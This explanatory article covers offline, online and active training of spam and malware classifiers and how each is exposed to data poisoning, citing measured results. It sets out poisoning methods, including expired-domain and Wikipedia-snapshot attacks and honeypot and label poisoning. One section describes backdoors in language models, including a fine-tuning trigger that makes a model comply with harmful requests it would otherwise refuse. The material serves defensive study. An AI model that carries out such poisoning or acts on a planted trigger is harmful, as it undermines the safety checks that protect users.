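# Offline and online training of classifiers, and why active learning is more exposed to poisoned data

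## What do offline, online and active training mean?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Spam filters sort email into spam and legitimate mail, malware detectors sort files into harmful and harmless ones, and some classifiers screen the requests that people send to language models. Developers build most classifiers by machine learning, which means they fit a model to examples that people have already labeled by class instead of writing the sorting rules by hand. They can then freeze the model or keep fitting it to data that arrives while the classifier is in use. Continued fitting keeps the classifier up to date, but it also gives anyone who can send it data some influence over what it learns. In active learning, the system selects which examples people will label, and outsiders may be able to influence that selection as well.

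### Fitting and refitting a spam filter

A simple spam filter represents an email as a list of numbers, x, with a 1 for each word in its vocabulary that occurs in the message and a 0 for each word that does not. The email's correct label, y, is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The training set is a collection of labelled emails. The filter has one weight per word, and for each new message it adds up the weights of the words present, a sum written w·x. If the sum is above zero, the filter sends the message to the spam folder. The decision boundary between the two classes consists of the messages whose sum is exactly zero. A legitimate email in the spam folder is a false positive, and a spam email in the inbox is a false negative.

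Logistic regression, a common model of this kind, also turns the sum into a probability:

P(spam) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

On the decision boundary this probability is one half, and it moves towards 0 or 1 as a message gets further from the boundary.

In offline training, developers fit the weights once on a fixed dataset before deployment and leave them unchanged afterwards. They look for the weights that minimise the total loss over that dataset. The loss for one email grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label; for logistic regression it is log(1 + e^(−y w·x)). Developers usually add a penalty on large weights, called a regulariser and written Ω(w), so that a few words do not dominate the result.

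Online training is any updating of a deployed classifier with newly collected data. With streaming updates, the model changes after each new example or small batch. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, write the standard rule for one new example (xₜ, yₜ) as:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ (∇ℓ(wₜ, (xₜ, yₜ)) + ∇Ω(wₜ))

Here ℓ is the loss, and its gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it makes the model fit the new example a little better. The learning rate ηₜ sets the size of the step and typically shrinks over time. For the logistic loss, leaving out the penalty, the rule reduces to:

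new w = old w + η · q · y · x

where q is the probability that the current model gives to the wrong label. The worse the model did on the message, the larger the correction.

Suppose the word "prize" has weight 1.5 and "invoice" has weight −1.0. An email arrives that contains both words and no others that the filter has weights for. The sum is 0.5, so the filter gives the email a 62% probability of being spam, and the user confirms that it is. With q = 0.38 and a learning rate of 0.5, both weights rise by about 0.19. The increase for "prize" is desirable, but the increase for "invoice" has a side effect: the next legitimate email whose only weighted word is "invoice" gets a spam probability of 31% instead of 27%.

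Periodic retraining is the slower form of online training. The operator collects new emails for perhaps a month, retrains the model on them (usually together with the old data), and deploys the new version. Between updates, the filter behaves like one trained offline.

Sources use "online" differently, which causes confusion. Google's developer course *Production ML systems* applies "online training" to any model that its owners train "continuously or at least frequently", which includes monthly retraining. Research papers often use "online learning" only for streaming updates. Wang and Chaudhuri use it for data that arrives one example at a time. Monteleoni and Kääriäinen's *Practical Online Active Learning for Classification* (2007) has a stricter category, "strongly online" methods, which process the data in sequence and store none of the examples already labelled. A model trained on a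 stream may still stay fixed once it is deployed. In what Wang and Chaudhuri call the semi-online setting, a developer runs through a stream of examples once and deploys only the final weights. In their fully-online setting, the model keeps changing while people rely on it.

According to Google, training a model once is simpler but the model can go out of date, while training it frequently lets it adapt to new data but takes more computing and monitoring. A model that is no longer trained goes out of date because of concept drift, which is change over time in the data a classifier receives or in the correct answers for that data.

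### Active learning

Someone has to supply the labels, and the effort this takes varies by field. Spam labels can seem easy to get because users mark unwanted messages anyway, and Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives the "spam" flag as an example of a label that takes little or no effort to obtain. Sculley, in *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering*, points out that trustworthy labels for messages may still be hard to obtain. For speech, Settles cites an estimate that marking up the individual sounds in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording itself.

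Active learning spends a limited labelling budget on examples that the system itself picks. The loop has four steps:

1. Score. The current model makes a prediction for each unlabelled example, and an acquisition function turns the prediction into a score for how useful a label would be.
2. Select. The system takes the examples with the best scores.
3. Label. A labeller, who may be a person or another system, supplies the right answer for each of them.
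4. Retrain. The system adds the new examples to the labelled set, fits the model again and returns to the first step.

The pool-based version, which IEEE's *Active learning* describes as the most common in practice, starts with a large collection of unlabelled examples and ranks all of them in each round. The stream-based version handles examples as they arrive and decides immediately whether to request a label, for instance by comparing the score with a threshold. TREC (2007), an evaluation exercise for text retrieval systems, gave spam filters a stream-based task. Each filter could request up to a fixed number of labels, and had to decide whether to request one for each message it classified. Sculley chose the same setting because repeatedly ranking a whole pool takes a lot of computation.

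Most acquisition functions in common use measure uncertainty. Write p₁ for the probability of the class the model finds most likely, p₂ for the next, and so on. The three standard measures are:

- Least confidence: 1 − p₁. The system picks the examples with the highest value.
- Margin: p₁ − p₂. The system picks the examples with the lowest value.
- Entropy: −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, summed over all classes. The system picks the examples with the highest value.

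For a message that the filter considers 98% likely to be spam and another that it considers 55% likely, they come out as follows.

| Measure | Confident (0.98, 0.02) | Uncertain (0.55, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Margin | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Entropy, in bits | 0.14 | 0.99 |

All three send the second message to the labeller. With only two classes they always rank examples the same way, as Settles notes, because each one amounts to choosing the examples whose probability is nearest to one half. In the spam filter, these are the emails closest to the decision boundary.

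With three classes, the measures can select different examples. Suppose the filter sorts mail into inbox, promotions and spam, and gives one message probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and another 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25. Margin picks the first message because its top two classes are almost level. Least confidence narrowly picks the second, and entropy picks it by a wide gap (1.52 bits against 1.07). Experiments comparing the three have given mixed results, so the best choice may depend on the application. Other methods use criteria besides uncertainty. Query-by-committee trains several models and picks the examples on which their predictions differ most, while diversity-based methods pick examples to cover different regions of the data.

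Active learning can give considerably more accuracy per label. Settles illustrates this with an artificial set of 400 points in two overlapping clusters. A logistic regression model trained on 30 randomly chosen points classified 70% of the rest correctly, compared with 90% when the 30 points were chosen for uncertainty. The advantage was smaller on real text. With 30 labelled newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, accuracy was 81% with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random sampling.

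### Two separate questions

Active learning can be offline or online, because it concerns who or what chooses the training data, not whether the model changes after deployment. People often treat it as a kind of online training, and both do involve fitting a model more than once. A company can run the active learning loop on an archive of old email, stop when the labelling budget runs out, and freeze the result. It can also retrain every month on all the mail its users report, or on a random sample of traffic, without using an acquisition function. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes using active learning both to train a model from scratch on a small labelling budget and to adapt a deployed model to data unlike what it was trained on.

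| | No acquisition function: all the data, or a random sample | An acquisition function picks what to label |
|---|---|---|
| Model frozen at deployment | Fit the filter once to an archive of labelled email | Label the most uncertain emails in an archive, fit the filter, then freeze it |
| Model updated after deployment | Retrain monthly on all reported mail or on a random sample of traffic | Request labels for uncertain incoming mail and keep learning from the answers |

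In the bottom right cell, an outsider can both send the filter new data and shape that data so that the acquisition function selects it.

### Poisoning and evasion

Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples so that the trained model errs as the attacker wishes. The "invoice" example above needs only repetition to become an attack. If a spammer sends the same message over and over, and users correctly mark each copy as spam, the twelfth copy pushes the weight of "invoice" above zero. From then on the filter sends an honest email with that one known word to the spam folder. (The arithmetic assumes a constant learning rate, no regulariser, and no legitimate invoices in between to pull the weight back down.)

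Evasion leaves the model unchanged. A spammer who adds harmless words to an advertisement to get it past the filter changes only that message. But if the filter later trains on the message, it can also poison the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that passed uncertain inputs to human analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers found 100 that attackers had disguised to evade the detector, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring images. If the operator had used the analysts' verdicts as training labels, the attackers' pages would also have entered the training set.

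Poisoning attacks can be indiscriminate or targeted. An indiscriminate attack, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning, degrades the model's overall performance until people stop using it. In early work on spam filters that they describe, the attacker sends spam full of words from ordinary correspondence, and the filter starts to block ordinary correspondence. A targeted attack changes the result for a few chosen inputs, such as one sender's mail. Routine accuracy figures usually reveal an indiscriminate attack but can miss a targeted one, because a filter that errs only on one sender's mail can score as well as before.

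A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues demonstrated the first one in 2017, on image classifiers. They added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. The attacker therefore has to alter both the training data and, later, the inputs to the finished model.

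Many attackers cannot change labels, but they can still use clean-label poisoning, in which every planted example carries the label an honest labeller would give it. The spam with "invoice" in it is one example, since it really is spam. A spammer could also build a backdoor by sending harmless newsletters with the same odd string in each footer. Readers rightly keep the newsletters, and the filter learns to treat the string as a sign of legitimate mail. The spammer later puts the string into advertisements. Vassilev and colleagues report that clean-label backdoors typically need more planted examples than those with false labels, but require less access. Honest and careful labelling does not prevent these attacks, because the labels are already correct.

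Three rates describe a poisoning attack. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's test inputs that the trained model misclassifies as the attacker intended. The poisoning rate is the attacker's share of the data, and it depends on which data are counted. If a pool of 50,000 emails contains 500 planted ones, and an active learner picks 1,000 emails for labelling, 200 of them planted, the poisoning rate is 1% in the pool but 20% in the newly labelled set. The selection rate is the share of planted examples that the learner picks, which is 40% here. A random draw of 1,000 emails would have included about ten planted ones.

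Researchers also sort attackers into three levels by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's architecture and its settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the system's answers to queries. If those answers include probabilities as well as verdicts, the attacker can tell how near a message lies to the decision boundary. Grey-box attackers fall in between. For instance, they may have data similar to the training set, use it to build a substitute model, design the poison against that model and hope that the poison works on the real one. Wang and Chaudhuri study a white-box attacker who knows every example in the stream, the order in which they arrive and any defence in place, and who may alter a limited number of the examples. They grant that this is a strong assumption, but argue that secrecy is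 poor protection because attackers can often work out a system's parameters from outside.

Not all authors define white-box and grey-box attackers the same way. Zhi and colleagues call their attacker white-box because he has the model's architecture and parameters, but he is grey-box under the institute's definitions because he has no access to the original training data.

A static attacker must choose all the poisoned data before training begins, while an adaptive attacker can observe the model as it learns and choose the next poisoned example accordingly. An attacker who knows the whole data stream and the training procedure in advance gains nothing from observing the model, because they can calculate every state it will pass through. An attacker who knows less can learn some of the missing information each time they observe the model.

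## What does a classifier gain by training after deployment?

Training after deployment restores accuracy lost to concept drift, so a classifier gains a lot from it where the data change quickly and little where they are stable. Most of the good measurements come from malware detection, where researchers have dated collections of files going back years and can train a detector on one period and test it on the next. In all the experiments below, nobody tampers with the training data.

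### Why a frozen classifier decays

Concept drift covers several kinds of change. The mix of inputs can change, such as when a phone's operating system update gives ordinary apps new functions. The proportion of each class can change, such as when a wave of spam arrives. The right answer for a given input can also change, such as when a set of permissions that only harmless apps used to request becomes typical of malware. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) notes that these changes are hard to separate in real data, and that security researchers usually call all of them concept drift.

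A frozen classifier relies on whatever features distinguished the classes during the training period. Malware developers have a reason to change those features, while makers of ordinary apps have no particular reason to. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services and keep changing them until no scanner raises an alarm. By the time a detector has to classify these programs, their developers have already removed much of what it would recognise. Consistent with this, Alam and colleagues found in two collections of Android apps that their detectors were consistently less confident about malware than about harmless apps.

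Accuracy is a poor measure of this decay when malware is rare. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, note that 94% of the apps in one large collection are harmless, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 94% of the time. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged files that really are malware) with recall (the share of malware that the detector flags):

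F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Chen and colleagues trained a detector on one year of Android apps and then stopped updating it. Within six months, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.99 to 0.76.

Saul and colleagues saw a slower decline on Windows files, from 0.975 to 0.91 over a year, caused by both changes in known malware families and the growth of new ones. They trained a decision-tree model on files from September 2019. Among malware families seen in training, it missed 3.6% of samples in October 2019 and 15.3% in September 2020, so the old families had changed. Over the same period, families absent from the training data grew from 3% of all malware to 15%, and the model missed 27% of their samples in the last month.

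### How much retraining recovers

In an early test by Chen and colleagues, a malware detector that was never retrained missed an average of 38% of malware over seven years of data. With monthly retraining on 200 new apps labelled by analysts, the best earlier active learning method missed 14%, and Chen and colleagues' own method missed 9%.

In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) ran 400 experiments to find out how often a model needs retraining. They trained models to tell one family of Android malware from another, using all 20 ordered pairs of five large families. For each pair, they sorted one family's samples by date and split them into batches of 50, with 30 for training and 20 for testing. A static model learned only from the first batch. With periodic retraining, a new model replaced the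 old one at every batch. In the remaining experiments, the model was replaced only when a drift detector detected a change in the samples.

The drift detectors need no labels. The one that did best overall, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around the typical samples of a batch. If the ratio of samples outside the boundary to samples inside it changes by more than a set amount in a later batch, the system retrains. The researchers also tried a detector that sorts samples into clusters and checks whether the clusters have become more or less distinct, and a statistical test of whether two batches come from the same distribution. For a small neural network, the results were:

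| Retraining | Accuracy | Retrainings per task (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.825 | 0 |
| At every batch | 0.967 | 91 |
| On drift, one-class support vector machine | 0.949 | 32 |
| On drift, clustering | 0.948 | 38 |
| On drift, statistical test | 0.938 | 28 |

With the best drift detector, the network kept 87% of the gain from periodic retraining while retraining about a third as often. The paper reports the savings as percentages, and the counts are conversions for a family of average length, 92 batches.

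A working malware detector would probably gain less. The models in these experiments separated malware families from each other, not malware from harmless software, and the static model had only 60 training samples. The researchers also tuned each model's settings on its test samples, so they describe the results as an upper bound. They repeated this tuning for every batch with periodic retraining, but did it only for the first batch with the static model, so some of the 14-point gap may come from tuning rather than newer data.

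Saul and colleagues tested a more realistic routine on their Windows files. Each month they labelled a random 1% of the previous month's files (about 70) and retrained the detector with them. The average F1 score rose from 0.966 to 0.978, and the share of malware that the detector missed fell from 6.4% to 4.2%.

They also found a way to resist drift without retraining. They ran each file in a sandbox, which is an isolated test machine, and had a large language model write detection rules from the reports of what known malware did there. A system that combined these rules with the frozen detector and the language model's own verdicts had the same F1 score, 0.975, at the start and end of the year. This may work because malware authors can change a file's contents more easily than the actions it needs to do harm. But the system needs a sandbox report for every file, which can take five minutes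 or more, and some malware detects the sandbox and stays inactive. The files also date from 2019 and 2020, so they could have been in the language model's training data. To check for this, the researchers repeated the rule-writing on malware from 2026, and the rules caught 93.9% of it, compared with 94.2% in the original data.

### Training on the model's own labels

True labels often arrive late because analysts are scarce and sandboxes have long queues. Pseudo-labelling uses the model's own confident predictions as labels in the meantime. For instance, if a detector gives a new app a 98% probability of being harmless, the system adds the app to the training set as harmless and retrains. When drift is gradual, each month's model is still right about most of the next month's files, so the model can keep up with the change by training on its own predictions.

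When a confident prediction is wrong, however, retraining on it makes the model more confident in its mistake. Researchers call this self-poisoning, and it can happen without an attacker. Alam and colleagues describe DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that retrained on its own predictions. Its performance collapsed when other researchers tested it with a realistic proportion of harmless apps.

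The paper's own method, also called ADAPT, requires more confidence to label a file harmless than to label it malware. For one model, the starting thresholds were 0.97 for harmless and 0.70 for malware. The reasoning is that malware authors try to imitate harmless software, but makers of harmless software don't do the reverse. The table gives average F1 scores for XGBoost, a decision-tree model, and for an improved version of DroidEvolver, which uses simpler models.

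| Test data | XGBoost, frozen | XGBoost, own labels (ADAPT) | Improved DroidEvolver, own labels | XGBoost, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2020–21 | 0.449 | 0.571 | 0.347 | 0.683 |
| Android apps, 2013–18 | 0.665 | 0.732 | 0.423 | 0.855 |
| Windows files, 2020 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.908 | 0.996 |
| Windows files, 2018 | 0.923 | 0.935 | 0.769 | 0.931 |
| PDF files, six weeks of 2012 | 0.979 | 0.986 | 0.608 | 0.992 |

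On the Android apps, ADAPT recovered between a third and a half of what true labels would have, but in the older collection it also raised the false positive rate from 1.0% to 2.3%. On the Windows and PDF files, the frozen model was already so good that there was little to gain, and the improved DroidEvolver scored 8 to 37 points below the frozen model.

### Why choosing the examples saves labels

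Suppose every email has a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1. Emails that score above some unknown cut-off are spam, and the rest are legitimate. The learner has to find the cut-off to within 0.001.

If the learner labels n randomly chosen emails, their scores will be about 1/n apart on average. It therefore needs on the order of 1,000 labels before the nearest labelled emails on either side of the cut-off are about 0.001 away from it. Almost all of these labels are wasted on emails far from the cut-off, whose class the learner could already have inferred.

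A learner that chooses its examples can use binary search. It first requests the label of an email with a score of 0.5. If that email is legitimate, the cut-off must be higher, so it next requests the label of one with a score of 0.75. Each label halves the interval that can contain the cut-off, and after ten labels the interval is 1/1,024 wide. A precision of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labels but only about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones. For a precision of one millionth, that is about a million random labels or 20 chosen ones. Uncertainty sampling approximates this search, because the emails with the least certain predictions lie inside the remaining interval.

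The calculation assumes that every label is correct, that a cut-off separates the classes perfectly, and that the learner can find an unlabelled email near any score it needs. If spam and legitimate mail overlap around the cut-off, labels there will conflict and the learner will need several of them. Real emails also differ in thousands of ways, not just one. In practice the savings are much smaller, as in Settles's example of the newsgroup posts.

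Alam and colleagues measured the benefit under drift by adding 50 labels a month to the training set, either for random files or for the files that the model was least confident about. Two of their tasks were to detect Android malware, and two were to sort Windows files into ten malware families and a harmless class. The F1 scores for XGBoost were:

| Task | Frozen | 50 random labels a month | 50 uncertain labels a month |
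|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware, 2020–21 | 0.449 | 0.625 | 0.813 |
| Android malware, 2013–18 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 0.887 |
| Windows families, 2020 | 0.710 | 0.731 | 0.739 |
| Windows families, 2018 | 0.624 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

On the Android data, having new labels and choosing them well each contributed a large part of the improvement. On the Windows families from 2018, nearly all of the improvement came from having new labels, and which files were labeled hardly mattered. The Android scores should be read with some caution, because the researchers tuned the frozen and retrained models in separate experiments. On the newer Android apps, labeling 50 apps a month that the classifier was uncertain about gave a higher score (0.813) than retraining on true labels in the previous table (0.683), so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

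The same test included the method of Chen and colleagues, which trains a neural network to place similar apps close together and requests labels for apps that fit badly with their neighbours. Chen and colleagues had reported that it needed up to eight times fewer labels than earlier active learning methods. Alam and colleagues removed duplicate apps from the data and tested the method with 50 labels a month. It scored 0.685 and 0.867 on the two Android collections, lower on both than plain uncertainty sampling with XGBoost.

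### When the gain is small or negative

Even where drift is mild, every update requires labels and computing, and a bad update, caused for example by wrong labels, can leave the model worse than before. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of active learning in which the labeller made mistakes. Performance fell significantly, and the study found no acquisition function that withstood the errors better than the others.

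A model can also get worse at classifying older cases as it trains on newer ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This matters for security because an attacker can reuse old malware. Alam and colleagues tested the models from the last month of their Android experiments on the first year of test data. On the 2020–21 apps, these final models did worse than the models in use at the time. Forgetting does not always happen, though, since the final neural network did better than its predecessors on the 2013–18 apps.

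*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that acquisition functions can do no better than random choice when the learner starts with very few labels, when it selects many examples at once, or when the data have shifted. Concept drift creates a need for new labels, but it can also make the choice of examples less reliable. Acquisition scores come from the current model, and a poor model's uncertainty may be misleading. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), on searches for rare documents, warns that a biased starting set may distort the probabilities that uncertainty sampling relies on.

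*Benchmarking Active Spot Selection for Cost-Efficient Spatial Transcriptomics* (2026) found that the number of labels affected whether active selection beat random selection at predicting gene activity in tissue samples. In breast cancer samples, active selection did better in only 4 of 16 comparisons with 10% of the spots labeled, but in 12 of 16 with 50% labeled. The average differences were small in both cases, and predicting gene activity is not classification, so the result may not carry over to detecting spam or malware.

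How well random selection compares with other methods also depends on the type of data. In *Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions* (2026), random selection had an average winning rate of 30% on a collection of heart recordings, against 21% for margin sampling, but margin sampling did better on two image collections. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) presents a method that beat random selection overall on three-dimensional medical scans, but lost to an improved form of random selection in roughly 20% of comparisons. In *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), random selection stayed behind most other methods on one set of tabular data, even when labels were plentiful.

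Earlier comparisons conflict as well. Gonsior and colleagues found three surveys that all favoured uncertainty-based methods but each recommended a different one. They also describe a repeat of a large benchmark, in which more than half of the methods had no significant advantage over random selection. They suspect that differences in experimental settings, such as the dataset, the model and the number of examples selected at once, explain much of the disagreement. In malware research, Saul and colleagues report that an earlier study using their Windows files found random selection about as good as more complex methods, while Chen and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that uncertainty sampling performs very well.

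Uncertainty sampling also has trouble finding the model's confident mistakes. If a detector gives files from a new malware family a 2% probability of being malicious, those files rank near the bottom of the list for labelling, and the detector keeps missing them. In a case study by Chen and colleagues, the older active learning method did not select samples from the family that caused the most misses. Acquisition functions that also favor variety can reduce this problem, because they select unfamiliar files for labelling even when the model is confident about them. According to *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, functions that combine uncertainty and variety produce the largest gains over random selection.

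## Where can poisoned data get in, before deployment and after?

Even if developers train a classifier once and then freeze it, an attacker can poison it by planting data in the sources they collect the training set from. Online training leaves those sources exposed, adds other routes and gives the attacker more than one attempt, because the classifier keeps learning from messages, files and reports that outsiders send.

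### Planting data before collection

Most research on data poisoning assumes that the attacker can already change the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) presents two ways someone with little money could do this to popular datasets taken from the web.

An attacker can poison a dataset that is distributed as a list of web addresses. The publishers of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, distribute each image's address and caption, and developers download the images themselves, sometimes long afterwards. By then some of the domain names have expired, and an attacker can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, and that $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the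 images in each of the ten datasets they examined. The attacker can't change the captions, because they come from the published list.

The other method relies on timing. Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, but many developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. The snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker who knows to the minute when an article will be copied can edit it just beforehand. The snapshot keeps the planted text even after editors remove it from the site.

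Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. They warned the publishers, who then added hashes to six of the ten datasets. Hashes are digital fingerprints that let developers check that a file is the one the publisher saw. But this check also rejects an image that a website's owner has harmlessly resized.

### How much planted data is enough?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs a certain percentage of the training data, as researchers used to assume. If so, the largest models would be the hardest to poison, because they train on the most text. The paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, is a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It concerns language models, which generate text, not classifiers.

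The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Half of the models, including all those of the two larger sizes, trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest of these trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or double that amount per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

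To measure success, the researchers had the models continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is higher when text is less probable, and an increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. For comparison, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker who timed edits to Wikipedia could control about 0.27% of one well-known training corpus.

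The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that teaches a model how to respond. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. This task is closer to classification, since the model in effect either complies or refuses. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors.

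Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the main experiments did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since found that a more harmful backdoor can survive such training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, when the attacker controls 0.1% of the pretraining text. In its account of the 250-document study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training set at all, so needing fewer may help less than it seems.

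### What online training adds

A classifier that keeps learning needs new inputs and usually new labels. An attacker may control the inputs, the labels, both, or neither, depending on where they come from.

| Source of new data | Who controls the input | Who controls the label |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | Whoever sends the message | The user who reports it |
| Submitted samples, such as files uploaded to a malware scanner | Whoever submits the file | Analysts or other detectors |
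| Honeypots | Whoever contacts the decoy | A fixed rule that treats everything received as malicious |
| Purchased labels | Usually the operator | The paid labellers |
| The model's own predictions | Whoever supplies the unlabelled data | The current model |

When labels come from user reports, the division of control between attacker and labeler protects the filter less than it seems to. A spammer cannot choose the label, but can predict that recipients will report spam as spam. An attacker who opens accounts on the same mail service can also send messages to themselves and report them however they like. When the training data comes from submitted samples, an analyst or another detector assigns the labels, so the attacker has to plant files that do damage even with the label they receive.

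Honeypots are decoy email addresses or machines that exist only to attract attacks. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact one, so operators can label everything it receives as malicious without inspecting it. An attacker can therefore get any data labeled malicious by sending it to a honeypot. *The security of machine learning*, a 2010 survey by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, describes a closely related attack by Chung and Mok on a system called Autograph. Autograph looked for machines scanning a network, treated them as infected with a worm, and derived blocking rules from their traffic. The attacker's machine first scanned the network to appear infected, then sent traffic that imitated ordinary requests to a chosen service. Autograph derived a rule from this traffic and blocked the real requests.

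The survey also describes an attack that makes Polygraph, a virus detector, miss malicious traffic. While Polygraph is collecting samples, the attacker adds the same irrelevant feature to every malicious one. Polygraph learns to treat that feature as a necessary part of the virus, so it fails to detect the virus when the attacker later leaves the feature out.

When an operator buys labels, it chooses the inputs and outsiders supply the answers, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) reports that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the labels, without altering any images. Developers also buy labels for offline training, but a classifier retrained every month needs a new batch of labels each time.

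When a model trains on its own predictions, nobody outside chooses the labels, yet an attacker can still steer them. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, demonstrated this with image classifiers that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify one particular picture of a cat as a dog. The attack has three steps:

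1. Find a picture of a dog that is in the labelled set.
2. Blend it with the cat picture in varying proportions, to make a series of images that changes gradually from the dog to the cat.
3. Add the series to the unlabelled data.

The model labels the first image "dog" because it is nearly identical to the labelled dog. Once the model has trained on that image, it labels the next one "dog" too, and this continues along the series until it labels the cat "dog". Planting a single unlabelled image near the decision boundary fails, because the model gives it the correct label.

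The attack needed to poison only 0.1% of the unlabelled data, while a comparable clean-label attack on ordinary training needed to poison 1% of the labelled data. More accurate training methods were easier to attack, apparently because they are better at extending a label to similar images. The attacker needs to know some of the labelled set. Carlini tested the attack within single training runs, not on deployed classifiers. A malware detector that retrains each month on its own predictions repeats the same loop more slowly, so it may be vulnerable to a slower version of the attack.

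### Repeated attempts, and what freezing prevents

An attacker who misses the collection date for an offline dataset has to wait for the next model. If a filter retrains every week, the attacker gets 52 chances a year, and the small effects of several attacks can add up. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues warned in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) that gradual attacks on a continuously trained system may be hard to detect, because the system is supposed to change.

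The attacker also gets feedback between attempts. A spammer with an account on the mail service can send a test message after each update and see which folder it lands in. Barreno and colleagues note that even a reply such as "Request denied" helps an attacker work out what a system accepts, and that a few well-chosen probes may be enough if the attacker knows the learning algorithm.

The operator also has less time to inspect the data. A developer can spend months on a dataset for offline training, but weekly retraining leaves at most a week, and streaming updates leave almost no time. Hiring people to check everything would also defeat the purpose of methods that use unlabelled data, which, as Carlini points out, developers collect because nobody has to review it.

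Finally, a classifier's errors can end up in its next round of training data. This happens most directly when the model supplies its own labels, but it can also happen with user reports. People rarely look in their spam folders, so they may never correct a legitimate email that ends up there. If the operator counts uncorrected verdicts as right, the next version of the filter trains on the mistake.

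Once a model is frozen, data that arrives later can't alter it, so the developers have one dataset to audit and one version to test. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker must choose the planted data before the defenders inspect the dataset and the trained model. Online training weakens that advantage, since the attacker can choose new data to plant after each inspection.

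But freezing a model does not remove poison already in its training data. Developers cannot check billions of web pages by hand, and tests can miss a backdoor if they do not include the trigger. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, poisoned models did about as well on standard tests as clean ones. Freezing may even preserve a backdoor that further training would weaken. When the same researchers continued training a language model on clean text, a trigger that made it switch from English to German gradually worked less often. Attackers can also still evade a frozen model, and they can probe it for as long as it stays in use without an update making their results obsolete.

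### A taxonomy of attacks

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed classifying attacks on learning systems by three features, and they refined this scheme in the 2010 survey.

- Influence. A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits or probes the classifier as it is.
- Security violation. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs past the classifier. An availability attack makes the system unusable, usually by causing it to block harmless inputs.
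- Specificity. A targeted attack concerns one input or a small group of inputs, and an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of them.

These choices are independent, so they give eight kinds of attack. The survey illustrates them with a spam filter:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Send harmless mail containing the words of a planned advertisement, so that the filter later accepts the advertisement | Send spam containing ordinary words, so that the filter later blocks ordinary mail |
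| Exploratory | Reword an advertisement until the filter accepts it | Send spam under the victim's address, so that bounces and angry replies flood the victim's inbox |

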